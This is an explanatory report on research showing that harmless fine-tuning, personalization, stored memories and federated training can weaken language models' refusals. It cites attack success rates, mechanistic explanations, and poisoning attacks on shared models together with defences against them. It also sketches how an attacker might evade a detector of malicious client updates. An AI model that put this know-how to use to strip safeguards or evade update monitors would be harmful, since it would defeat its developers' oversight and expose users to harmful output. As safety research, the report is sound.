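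How much refusals weaken also depends on the starting model. In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three models to imitate the same ten fictional characters and then measured refusals on three benchmarks. The average refusal rate fell by 22 percentage points for Llama 3 (from 95.1% to 73%), 13 points for Qwen 2.5 (from 94.3% to 81.3%), and 7 points for Gemma 2 (from 98.1% to 91.4%).

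Training settings can make a harmless dataset more or less damaging. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened safety more when Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate or used smaller batches. In *Benign Samples Matter!* (2025), Guan and colleagues found that harm increased as the learning rate rose above 0.00005, then levelled off. Djuhera and colleagues used 0.0001, five times the rate that Qi and colleagues used for Llama 2 in their main runs. The higher rate could account for part of the telecom result.

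Harm does not always increase with the amount of data. When Guan and colleagues picked the most damaging examples from Dolly, the harm peaked at 50 to 100 examples and then declined. They attribute the decline to larger selections including more examples that have little to do with safety. Even a small personal dataset could therefore have a large effect.

Training with LoRA doesn't reliably preserve refusals either. Fraser and colleagues found large losses with it and cite earlier work in which LoRA training on harmful examples cut refusals from 100% to about 1%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues also used LoRA but often found little lasting harm. LoRA's effect is hard to isolate by comparing these studies with ones that trained all the weights, because the models, data and learning rates also differed.

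The remaining variation comes from measurement. The training that raised Kimi-Audio's rate to 87.1% on AdvBench raised it only from 14.2% to 26.3% on another benchmark, SafetyBench. Judges also make mistakes. When Fraser and colleagues asked for insults to use against a relative at dinner, the trained Llama model replied with a vague remark about the economy, which the judge recorded as compliance. Mistral, after the same training, listed actual insults.

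Chance affects both the training and the answers a trained model gives. One trained model scolded the user for requesting abuse aimed at Asian students, but wrote a xenophobic attack when given the same request on another attempt. The Llama models also complied more often at a higher temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is and that someone running a model locally can change.

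### How close the training data comes to a person's own

None of the main datasets looks much like a person's messages and notes. Alpaca, Dolly and the telecom sets consist of questions with clear answers, written for a reader who wants information. Messages are full of half-sentences, private references and changes of subject. Few messages answer an instruction, and notes may not be addressed to anyone.

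It is unclear whether this makes personal data more or less dangerous. The experiment in which Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers suggests that it is more dangerous, since a person's private writing is very different from a chatbot's. But Alpaca and Dolly consist entirely of examples in which the assistant does as it is told, and a set of personal notes might contain few such examples, depending on how the software turns the notes into training data.

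Zhao and colleagues came closest to training one model per person. They trained 95 separate versions of Llama-3-8B, each on the lines and knowledge of one fictional character. On AdvBench, the average refusal rate fell from 98.5% to 74.8%, with larger drops for more villainous characters. But even the model trained to imitate Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, could justify harmful help in his playful tone.

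This suggests that adopting a particular voice can weaken refusals, which matters because people often personalize a model to copy their own voice. But film characters have exaggerated personalities, and a villain's lines are not entirely harmless data. The result also shows why developers should be wary of averages, since a personalization method could look acceptable on average across 95 test users and still seriously weaken refusals for a few of them.

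Personal information in training data may itself weaken safety. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, Choudhari and Singh compared customer-support models trained on data with personal details left in or removed. They report that leaving the details in weakened safety and caused more leaks. Unlike a private archive, however, customer-support records cover many people and a narrow range of subjects.

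Refusal tests can also miss damage from personalization. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model share personal information where it should not, for example with outside tools. The training data that caused this included user profiles and emotional conversations, both of which are common in personal archives. The affected models still scored well on standard safety benchmarks, so an assistant on a phone could pass a refusal test even though it had begun to share its owner's private information inappropriately.

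Some work on personalized writing is about impersonation rather than refusals. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (2025) argues that personalized models could help someone forge another person's tweets, emails or letters.

Research on personal adapters has focused on how well they predict a user's preferences. *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026) treats continued compliance with safety rules as a requirement for anyone who deploys the method. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) proposes storing eight numbers per user, which adjust components that all users share. This could make safety testing easier, because eight numbers allow far less variation between users than a full adapter does, and a developer could test many combinations in advance.

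We therefore lack direct evidence on what matters most here, which is how a model's refusals change after training on one real person's messages. An experiment to test this would not be hard to design. Volunteers could train adapters and run a refusal benchmark before and after on their own devices, then share only the scores.

### Personalization that leaves the weights alone

Most current products personalize by adding text to the prompt, and this can weaken refusals too. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that store facts from past conversations and retrieve the relevant ones for each new question. They gave ten simulated users long histories of harmless chat about work, hobbies and daily routines, then sent each assistant the same harmful requests with and without its memory. The instructions were otherwise the same, and the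 memory software always supplied three items.

The study tested five language models, each with five memory systems, and averaged the results over ten users. The attack success rate was higher with memory than without it in all 25 combinations.

| Model | Without memory | Lowest rate with memory | Highest rate with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% (A-Mem) | 29.3% (MemU) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% (Mem0) | 29.7% (A-Mem) |
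| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% (Mem0) | 24.9% (MemU) |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% (Mem0) | 22.2% (A-Mem) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% (Mem0) | 30.9% (LD-Agent) |

The increases of 15.8% to 243.7% that Guo and colleagues report are relative. In absolute terms, the rate rose by 3.7 to 21.9 percentage points, which is comparable to many of the losses from fine-tuning.

They argue that memories can weaken refusals by making harmful requests look reasonable. In one example, an assistant that remembered a user's hiking trips mistook a dangerous request for an innocent question about campfires. To test the idea, they added harmless conversations about a single theme, such as money troubles, depression or illness, to some users' histories. Attack success rose mainly for harmful requests related to the added theme. It stayed about the same or fell for unrelated requests, so the extra text alone does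 not explain the effect.

This would also explain why detailed memories did worse than abstract ones. Mem0, which stores relatively abstract summaries, had the lowest rate with four of the five models. A-Mem and MemOS, which keep detailed records of particular events, usually did worse. A record of last week's failed attempt to light damp wood is a much better excuse for a dangerous request about fire than a note that someone enjoys the outdoors. But the memory systems also differ in other ways, and with GPT-4o the detailed A-Mem had the lowest rate.

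The effect was stronger when the harmful request fitted the user's life. Guo and colleagues used a language model to rewrite 1,986 requests to fit users' lives, keeping them short and free of elaborate tricks. In a test with Qwen3-235B and MemOS, these succeeded about as often as ordinary harmful requests when the assistant had no memory, and far more often when it had one. The increase was largest for a simulated user who had lost close family and friends and relied on the assistant for emotional support, and small for one who mostly chatted about everyday activities.

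Personalization through prompts is easier to fix than personalization through changed weights. Guo and colleagues added a step that checks for memories that might seem to justify the request and, if it finds any, tells the model not to use personal information as a justification. With GPT-4o-mini and MemOS, this cut the attack success rate from 28.7% to 19.6%, below the rate without any memory, and the assistant answered questions about the user's history slightly better. With A-Mem, the rate fell from 29.7% to 24.1%, but the assistant answered those questions noticeably worse. A developer could include such a step in a phone's software without seeing any user's memories.

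The conversation histories were partly artificial, and each test was a single request rather than a longer exchange. Personal context can also make answers safer. In *CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark for educational assistants, giving a model a structured profile of the student raised the average safety score for all six models in one comparison. The profile helps the model judge what is safe for a particular student, whereas a model should refuse most of the requests Guo and colleagues used, whoever is asking.

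## Why would harmless training weaken refusals?

Refusals seem fragile because they depend on a small part of what a model computes, much of which affects how a response begins. Harmless training can disturb that part and still leave the model able to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Researchers disagree about exactly where the weakness is and why some harmless examples weaken refusals far more than others.

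### Refusals depend on the first few words

Each token a model writes depends on the ones before it, so a response that opens with "I cannot" will usually continue as a refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training relies on this, changing how the model begins its response to a harmful request and leaving the rest of its behavior mostly as it was. The paper calls this shallow safety alignment.

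"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96.1% of its responses to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the original Llama 2, which had no safety training, was made to open its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. So safety training could achieve most of its measured effect just by making a few opening words more likely.

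Safety training also does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example responses do not start giving harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In the reinforcement stage, a model that reliably opens with a refusal hardly ever produces the harmful text that the scoring system would penalize. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) gives a related explanation, that models tend to continue the way they began.

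Fine-tuning changes a model's predictions most in the first few tokens of a response. Qi and colleagues found this when they trained Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples, and just six updates raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports a similar effect in five models, where harmful training cut the probability of opening with a refusal from 52–92% to 3–7%. Harmless examples also open with an answer rather than an apology, so they presumably push the model in the same direction, but less strongly.

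To test this, Qi and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's predictions, mostly on the first five tokens. They trained Llama 2 on Samsum, a set of short dialogues with summaries, which is closer in form to personal messages than Alpaca is. Ordinary training raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training with the penalty raised it to 3.2%, and the model's summaries were almost as good.

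That is strong evidence for Llama 2, but Gemma 1.1 is harder to explain. It opened 96.7% of its responses to harmful requests with "I am unable", so its refusals look just as shallow. Yet ordinary training on Samsum raised its attack success rate only from 1.8% to 2%. Shallow refusals may make it possible for harmless training to weaken a model's guardrails, without making that likely.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* that refusals weaken more because they are so alike than because of their position. About half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests opened with "I cannot provide information". They trained a model to answer harmful requests with a stock refusal, an unrelated fixed sentence, or a safe response written for the specific request. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 updates, which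 suggests that it learns a stock refusal much as it memorizes any other string.

They then gave versions of Llama-3-8B these different kinds of safety training, followed by training on 10,000 harmless examples. Harmful responses rose from 41.9% to 79.8% in the model trained on stock refusals, and from 35.1% to 60.6% in the model trained on responses that explained what was wrong with the particular request. The wording of refusals therefore matters, but the explanations prevented only about a third of the increase. The safety training included only 1,000 harmful requests, so a commercial model might behave differently.

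Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, which should make its refusals less shallow. When they combined this method with stock refusals, Llama already gave harmful responses 77.4% of the time before the harmless training, and the rate rose only slightly afterwards, to 82%.

### A narrow path from recognizing harm to refusing

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that in the first phase of training, a model learns to recognize harmful content, and that safety training then connects this recognition to refusing. Harmless training could break the connection and leave the recognition intact.

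One experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and two versions of each with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and the other on 10,000. All six models were then trained on harmless Alpaca examples, and attack success was measured on HEx-PHI.

| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
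| Llama as shipped | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 71.2% | 44.8% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 67.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen as shipped | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 57.9% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 69.4% | 21.2% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 57.6% | 16.7% |

Training all the weights on 100 harmless examples raised the attack success rate to as much as 85.7%, and took only 25 updates at the batch size used. Extra safety training beforehand did not reliably protect the model. LoRA, the method a phone would use, did much less damage with 100 examples, but the damage increased with 5,000.

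In the runs that changed all the weights, the shipped Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55% after 100 examples. A developer that checked for usefulness would probably reject such a model, the objection Vishnubhotla and colleagues raised against earlier work. Still, the training weakened refusals far more than it reduced knowledge.

To see where refusals had become fragile, Guo and colleagues measured Fisher information. This is a measure of how strongly a model's probabilities for a chosen set of responses react to small changes in its weights. The reaction depends on the direction of the change, meaning the particular combination of weights that move together. If the weights move a small distance α in a direction whose Fisher value is λ, the model's refusal behavior departs from its starting point by roughly

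departure ≈ ½ × λ × α²

Sharpness is the largest λ, so it measures how much damage a small step does in the most sensitive direction. If sharpness rises tenfold, the same step in that direction does ten times as much damage.

Refusals depended on fewer directions than knowledge did. In the starting model, the most sensitive direction accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science questions. After training on 100 harmless examples, sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science questions in the last of the model's layers, the stacked processing steps that turn a request into a prediction. In the middle layers, sharpness for refusals kept falling.

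The 11.2-fold rise in sharpness may not have caused the loss of refusals. Guo and colleagues calculated sharpness from the gradients of refusal responses, and those gradients tend to grow when the model gives refusals a low probability. The loss of refusals may therefore have caused some of the rise. But this alone would not explain why the rise was confined to the last layers.

Next, they tracked the decision through the layers with a logit lens, which converts each layer's intermediate result into word predictions, as if the model stopped there. At each layer, they compared the top scores for refusal words and compliance words. In the safety-trained Llama, refusal words overtook compliance words near the end. After harmless training, the refusal score still rose through the later layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

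The final test was activation patching, in which researchers copy an intermediate result from one model into another while both process the same request. Copying the last layer's result from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the original gap between refusal and compliance scores. Copying in the other direction made the safe model favor compliance. Guo and colleagues concluded that the last layer is the main cause of the change.

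That conclusion seems too strong. The last layer's result almost completely determines the next word, so copying it comes close to copying the answer. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test and treated the last-layer copy as the upper limit of what patching can restore. The earliest layer at which a copy restored at least half of that limit was about halfway through the network in four of six models, and later in the other two. Damaged later layers could still produce a refusal if they received an undamaged result from an earlier layer.

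Lee and colleagues trained their models on harmful examples, so harmless training may weaken refusals by changing a different part of the model. So far, there is better evidence that refusal depends on a narrow part of a model's internal states than that it depends on the last layer. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), suppressing a single direction in those states cut a model's refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%.

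### The model can still recognize harm

A few safety examples are enough to bring refusals back. Guo and colleagues reduced attack success to 0% with 10 safety examples after training on 100 harmless ones, and with 50 safety examples after training on 5,000 harmless ones. They also reduced attack success without changing the weights, by forcing responses to open with an apology. It fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one version of Llama and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

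In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) restored refusals by training on a single example, a request about getting past security checks followed by a refusal. Training on Samsum had raised an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model's attack success rate from 1.5% to 30.9%, and training on this example reduced it to 0%. For Qwen2.5, the rate rose from 12.1% to 33.9%, then fell to 10.3%.

One example about computer security cannot teach a model that fraud, harassment and weapons are also harmful. The model must still be able to recognize those requests, and the example only has to make it refuse them again. This suggests that a device could restore accidentally lost refusals in its local model with little training. If harmless training had erased the model's ability to recognize harmful requests, each device might have needed to repeat much of the original safety training.

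However, the model's surviving ability to recognize harmful requests may owe little to safety training. Lee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to separate harmful from harmless requests using a model's internal states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.95 to 0.98 on models with safety training and 0.91 to 0.94 on the same models before they had any. Refusal seems to be a small addition to a distinction already present in the model's internal states.

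A model that refuses everything would also have an attack success rate of 0%. After their repairs, Guo and colleagues checked the models with multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which might not reveal this problem. Zhang and colleagues also tested open-ended answers, and a repaired Llama 2 did as well as the original, so at least that repair probably didn't make the model refuse everything.

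### Which harmless examples do the most damage?

Some harmless examples have gradients similar to those of harmful examples, so training on them moves the weights in similar directions and may undo safety training. This gradient-conflict explanation fits the findings of Roh and colleagues and of Guan and colleagues that some selections of harmless data do unusual damage. It also implies that a model should stay safe if nobody trains it on the conflicting examples.

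Guo and colleagues tested that implication. They ranked Alpaca examples by conflict using two published methods, one of them from Guan and colleagues, and trained the three versions of Llama on the 100 lowest-ranked examples. Attack success reached 52.7% to 70.6%, compared with 63.4% to 83% for random examples. They called the damage comparable and concluded that conflict worsens it but is not necessary for it. However, the results varied considerably. In one comparison, avoiding conflict lowered attack success from 83% to 54.2%, and in another the low-conflict examples did more harm than the random ones.

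The ranking methods may be part of the reason. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) developed a different score in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They trained one copy of a model on harmful material and another on safety preferences, and recorded how each copy's weights moved. A harmless example gets a high risk score if it moves the weights more toward the harmful copy than toward the safe one.

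They then trained models on groups of 1,000 Dolly examples, sorted by risk. The riskiest group raised attack success to 71.3% for Qwen3-8B and 79.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, while the least risky group left it at 2.6% and 4.7%. The ranking also carried over to other models. When they trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen on groups sorted with the 8-billion-weight model's scores, attack success was 28.9% for the riskiest group and 2% for the least risky.

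On Alpaca and Llama-3.1-8B, the same dataset and model that Guo and colleagues used, the riskiest group gave 65.8% and the least risky gave 0.4%. An older gradient-based ranking barely separated the groups, with 33.1% for the riskiest and 26.7% for the least risky. The low-conflict examples in the routing study may therefore not have been low-risk. But Wang and colleagues used LoRA in these runs, and changing all the weights might do damage regardless of which examples are used.

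Wang and colleagues also tracked the weights during ordinary harmless training. The weights moved steadily toward the harmful copy and hardly at all toward the safe one. In Qwen3-8B, most of this movement came early, while an automatic safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1 as the movement slowed. A model could therefore do well on a refusal test partway through training and become much less safe soon afterward. Steady drift does not easily explain the recovery that Vishnubhotla and colleagues observed in later passes, so it cannot describe every run.

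Harmless training often disturbs refusals, which is puzzling if refusals depend on only a few directions, because a random change to billions of weights would almost entirely miss them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that harmless training does miss these directions at first, but that gradients change as the weights change, which can gradually turn training toward them.

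Under their assumptions, movement in the sensitive directions grows at least with the square of training time, t. Damage grows with the square of that movement, as in the Fisher formula above, so

damage ∝ (t²)² = t⁴

Training for twice as long would then cause at least about 16 times as much damage. This could explain a sudden loss of safety after little early change, and it means that anyone who checked only the first gradients would underestimate the risk. But the result applies only to early training, and its simplest form assumes that the shipped model already behaves exactly as its developer intended.

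### Learning to answer instead of refuse

Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Training on helpful answers to these requests teaches the model to answer where it would have refused. Harmful fine-tuning teaches the same shift from refusing to answering, but on harmful requests. *Safety Offset Learning* examines when the shift spreads from harmless requests to harmful ones.

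Its clearest result compares two sets of harmless examples used to train Llama-3.1-8B. Before training, the model refused requests from the two sets at almost equal rates, 0.91 and 0.94. The attack success rate on AdvBench was 0.69 after training on the first set and 0.05 after training on the second.

The proposed explanation is that requests in the second set shared a superficial feature, so the model could learn to answer requests with that feature and keep refusing others. The first set offered no such shortcut, and the model became less inclined to refuse in general. The lack of a shortcut was not enough by itself, since attack success was 0.11 with a third set that also had none but that the model had refused only 33% of the time. The shift away from refusing therefore spreads only if it is large and the model has no easy way to confine it to the training examples.

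Across all nine sets, the initial refusal rate on its own hardly predicted the outcome (rank correlation 0.10). Each result came from one training run, so small differences mean little, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 0.69 and 0.05. The study measured attack success by string matching, which overstates how much harmful help the model actually gave.

The study did not confirm that the shift from refusing to answering was the cause. As a control, the researchers trained models to refuse the same kind of harmless requests. Attack success fell to zero, but the models also refused 66.5% to 100% of ordinary requests, so the test could not distinguish the proposed cause from a general breakdown.

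This explanation also covers only part of the problem. Models rarely refuse ordinary training requests, and before training, Llama refused only 2% of one set of Alpaca examples. In the same study, LoRA training on ordinary Alpaca data barely changed the models' safety. Other researchers found larger safety losses with Alpaca, which must have another cause, such as changes to the opening words or harsher training.

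### Which users are most at risk?

These experiments did not use real people's data, so what follows is inference. Personalization may weaken refusals most for people who write about harmless subjects that a model tends to refuse. Suppose a phone trains its assistant to reply as its owner, a pharmacist, would, and the pharmacist's messages include many frank answers about overdoses. The assistant would have refused some of those questions, so the training would teach it to answer them. The same could happen with assistants trained on the messages of security engineers, crime novelists and volunteers who advise drug users.

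Occasional messages of this kind would probably weaken refusals less. *Safety Offset Learning* varied the share of such examples in a training set of 1,000. Attack success was 15% when they made up half the set, 30% at 70%, 72% at 90% and 94% at 100%. A phone that trained only on the pharmacist's work messages would be riskier than one that mixed in family chat. Variety within the sensitive messages could weaken refusals further, because a set of very similar questions might give the model a shortcut.

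The inference depends on how closely refusals of harmless requests are linked to refusals of harmful ones, and the evidence is mixed. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, the internal states behind mistaken refusals overlapped with those behind ordinary answers, so a model might learn to answer requests it had wrongly refused without becoming less careful about harmful ones. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a closer link. Halving the weight of harmful requests in safety training made models answer more harmless but sensitive questions, but also lowered one safety score from 0.96 to 0.86.

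People with long histories may also face more risk. With LoRA, the shipped Llama's attack success rate was 2.4% after 100 harmless examples and 44.8% after 5,000. Personal adapters also seem to help these people the most, so the users with the best reason to personalize a model may be among those most likely to weaken its refusals. Short histories aren't necessarily safe either, as the telecom results showed.

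## What happens when many private devices train one shared model?

In federated learning, many devices train one shared model, so if training on a pharmacist's phone weakens refusals, some of the effect reaches everyone who uses that model. If the phone trained a personal adapter instead, the change would affect only the pharmacist's own assistant.

In return, the developer regains one of the checks lost to local personalization. It holds the shared model and can run a refusal benchmark on it before sending it to anyone.

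### One round of training

Each device or organization that takes part is called a client. According to Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Learning in Practice*, an account of Google's experience, federated averaging and its variants are among the most popular algorithms for this kind of training. A round has four steps:

1. The server chooses some of the clients and sends them the current shared model.
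2. Each client trains its copy on its own data for a few steps.
3. Each client sends back its new weights, or only the changes to them.
4. The server averages what it receives, and the result is the shared model for the next round.

In the standard version, clients with more data count for more:

θ(new) = Σ (nₖ / n) × θₖ

θₖ stands for the weights that client k sends back, nₖ is the number of training examples it has, and n is the total for all clients in the round. Suppose one phone has 100 examples and another has 300, and after training, a weight is 1.0 on the first phone and 2.0 on the second. Its new shared value is 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.75 × 2.0 = 1.75. With LoRA, the clients train and send only their adapters, which the server averages.

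Ordinary federated learning gives everyone the same model. Personalized federated learning leaves part of the model on the device. For example, each phone could have two adapters:

W = W₀ + shared adapter + personal adapter

In one approach, each phone trains a shared part and a personal part of the model but sends only the shared part to the server. Another approach is to finish training the shared model first and then let each phone fine-tune its own copy. Either way, the developer can test the shared part but not the personal part, which could weaken refusals just as any locally trained adapter could.

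### What Google trains this way

Google's keyboard app, Gboard, uses federated learning to train the small language models that predict the next word, complete phrases and rank candidate words as people type. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes models with 2.4 to 6.4 million weights. A phone joins a training round only when it meets conditions such as charging and having an unmetered connection. Each round combines updates from at least 6,500 phones, and training usually takes several thousand rounds.

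Before sending an update, each phone clips it, scaling it down if its overall size exceeds a set limit. The server then adds random noise to the sum of the updates. Together, these steps provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the result. *Synthetic and federated* (Xu and Zhang, 2025) reports that by July 2025, Google used this method to train all of Gboard's production language models that learn from user data.

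These models are tiny compared with a chat assistant. The 3-billion-weight model that Geyko and colleagues trained on an iPhone is about 470 to 1,250 times as large. In 2024, Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for federated training on phones at about 10 to 20 million weights, and considered models with billions of weights too large even with LoRA. A LoRA adapter may be small enough to upload easily, but the phone still has to run the whole frozen model to train it. Geyko and colleagues have since shown that a single recent phone can do this, though a federated system would need many such phones to be available and to finish training.

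Google trained the large language model behind Gboard's proofreading feature with artificial typing data, which it could inspect, instead of training it on people's phones. Xu and Zhang explain that Google generated this data and used small federated models to help judge which examples most resembled real use.

Gboard's small models, like the FUTO Keyboard's model, have little refusal behavior to lose, so the evidence on refusals comes from simulations. In these, researchers usually split public datasets among about ten imaginary clients.

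### Hiding each device's update

An update, like a personal adapter, can reveal details of the private data used to produce it. Secure aggregation addresses this by giving the server only the sum of the clients' updates.

Suppose three clients each want to change one weight, by 0.2, 0.3 and −2.0. Each pair of clients secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. One of the pair adds it to their update and the other subtracts it. If A and B agree on 4.0, A and C on −7.0, and B and C on 2.5, the server receives the numbers in the last column:

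| Client | True update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | + 4.0 − 7.0 | −2.8 |
| B | 0.3 | − 4.0 + 2.5 | −1.2 |
| C | −2.0 | + 7.0 − 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Sum | −1.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel in the sum. The server gets a total of −1.5 and an average of −0.5. Real protocols use much larger random numbers and can recover when a phone drops out partway through.

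Client C has reversed the direction of the change, since A and B alone would have averaged 0.25. But the server can't tell which client was responsible, because the same total could have come from an outlier at A or B, or from three clients that each sent −0.5. The server could discard the round if the total looked suspicious, but it wouldn't know which client to exclude from the next one.

If the server could see the individual updates, it could protect the model by using the median, which is 0.2. It could also clip each update to between −0.5 and 0.5, which would change C's update to −0.5 and the average to 0. Gboard's phones clip their own updates, which works for honest users, but a participant trying to poison the model could run altered software that skips this step. With secure aggregation, the server can't check for this by looking at each update.

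Google used secure aggregation for only two of the more than twenty Gboard models that Xu and colleagues describe. *Improving Gboard language models via private federated analytics* (Sun and Sun, 2024) describes a related use, in which Google counts new words across many phones without seeing which phone contributed each word.

### Participants who poison the shared model

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) raised the question of whether a few clients could make a shared language model unsafe. They simulated ten clients, each with 500 examples. Seven trained on ordinary chatbot conversations, and the other three trained on harmful requests paired with answers that complied. In each of 100 rounds, the server chose three clients and averaged their LoRA adapters.

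On the main safety measure, which used string matching to detect refusals, the model refused 82.9% of AdvBench's harmful requests without malicious clients and 49.8% with them. Its helpfulness score barely changed, from 4.19 to 4.14 on a ten-point scale, so a developer that tested only for helpfulness would not have noticed the problem.

Ye and colleagues started from the original Llama 2, which had no safety training, so the model had to learn to refuse from the honest clients' conversations while the malicious clients taught it not to. This differs somewhat from damaging the refusals of a finished assistant.

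They also tested six robust averaging methods, which are designed to be less affected by extreme updates than an ordinary average. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) explains the main kinds. A trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values for each weight. Krum selects the update closest to its neighbors, and Multi-Krum averages several such updates. Other methods look for clients whose updates are suspiciously similar to one another or inconsistent with their own earlier updates.

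None of the six methods helped much; the best raised the safety score from 49.8% to 56%. Ye and colleagues argue that honest and malicious clients both train the model to answer in detail instead of refusing, so their updates look alike. The researchers found no clear clusters when they compared the updates, and Krum gave two honest clients no influence at all.

The paper's own solution was to repair the shared model at the end. The server used another language model to generate 1,000 examples, some refusing harmful requests and the rest answering normal ones helpfully, then trained the shared model on them for 500 steps. This raised the safety score to 77.3%. When judged by MD-Judge, a language model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe, the repaired model scored 84.2%, compared with 66.2% for the model trained without any attack.

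This repair needs only the finished shared model, so it would work with secure aggregation. It also still worked with 100 clients, 30 of them malicious, raising the string-matching score from 37.3% to 79.2%. However, it can't fix any personal part of the model that stays on the device.

### A detector that reads individual updates

In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack with Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, using a similar simulation of ten clients, with three taking part in each round. When two clients were malicious, Llama's safety score fell from 90.8% to 60.8% as measured by string matching, and from 75.8% to 20.8% as measured by MD-Judge, so string matching may have missed much of the damage.

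The table shows string-matching scores with three malicious clients, for one of the four combinations of honest and malicious data that Tao and colleagues tested. DnC and FLAME are also defences against poisoned updates. The last three rows show versions of Tao and colleagues' own detector.

| Method | Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging, no malicious clients | 90.8% | 97.7% |
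| Ordinary averaging | 51.7% | 60.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 51.5% | 60.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 60.2% | 72.9% |
| DnC | 60.0% | 80.6% |
| FLAME | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Detector, checking every training step | 88.9% | 70.4% |
| Detector, checking the final update | 84.4% | 69.0% |
| Detector, checking a separate adapter | 91.9% | 97.9% |

For Llama, the existing defences scored between about 52% and 62% on this data, and one scored 36% on another combination. But for Qwen, two versions of the new detector did worse than several of the existing defences.

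The small number of clients per round makes the test hard for robust averaging, which generally assumes that most clients are honest. If three of ten clients are malicious and the server picks three of the ten at random each round, malicious clients will be the majority in about 18% of rounds. A system that combined thousands of randomly chosen clients would almost never have such a round. To guard against this case, the detector skips a round if its clients look too suspicious on average.

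To build the detector, Tao and colleagues simulated honest and malicious clients before the federated training began and recorded how each changed its LoRA adapter. They took the changes to the B matrices in the model's first layer, put them into one long list of numbers, x, and scaled the list to a standard length. They then trained a simple classifier to calculate

s = σ(a · x + c)

Here a and c are numbers that the classifier learns, and σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The score s is the estimated probability that the update is malicious. During the real training, the server uses these scores to give each client a trust factor, w, between 0 and 1. A client's share of the average becomes

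share of client i = nᵢwᵢ / Σ nⱼwⱼ

Suppose the three clients in the earlier example have equal amounts of data, and the detector gives A and B a trust factor of 1 and C a factor of 0.1. The weighted average is (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2) / 2.1, or about 0.14. Client C still has some influence but no longer reverses the change.

This success is compatible with Ye and colleagues' finding that malicious updates looked like honest ones. Ye and colleagues compared the updates with one another, without knowing in advance what a malicious update looks like. Tao and colleagues trained their classifier on labelled examples, so it could learn a difference too subtle to produce visible clusters.

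The detector may have learned a difference specific to its training examples. Tao and colleagues took those examples and the test clients' data from the same datasets, though without overlap. The detector also requires every client to start with an identical adapter, and a detector built for one model may not work on another. Its accuracy falls in later rounds as the shared model changes.

The best version avoids this last problem by having each client train a second adapter from a fixed starting point. The server uses this adapter only for detection and never adds it to the shared model. In the Llama tests, this version identified at least 99% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of honest ones. It added five minutes to a training run of about two and a half hours, but doubled the graphics memory required, from 20.6 to 41.2 GB.

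An attacker who knew about this design could probably defeat it by training the second adapter on harmless data and the real one on harmful data. The version that checks the final update was less reliable, but it is harder to fool this way because it checks the update that enters the model.

### Why detection conflicts with secure aggregation

The detector needs a separate score for every client, but ordinary secure aggregation gives the server only the sum. In the three-client example, the server could not calculate C's trust factor from the sum of −1.5. Robust averaging has the same problem, since the server can't find a median or discard extreme values without some way of comparing the individual updates.

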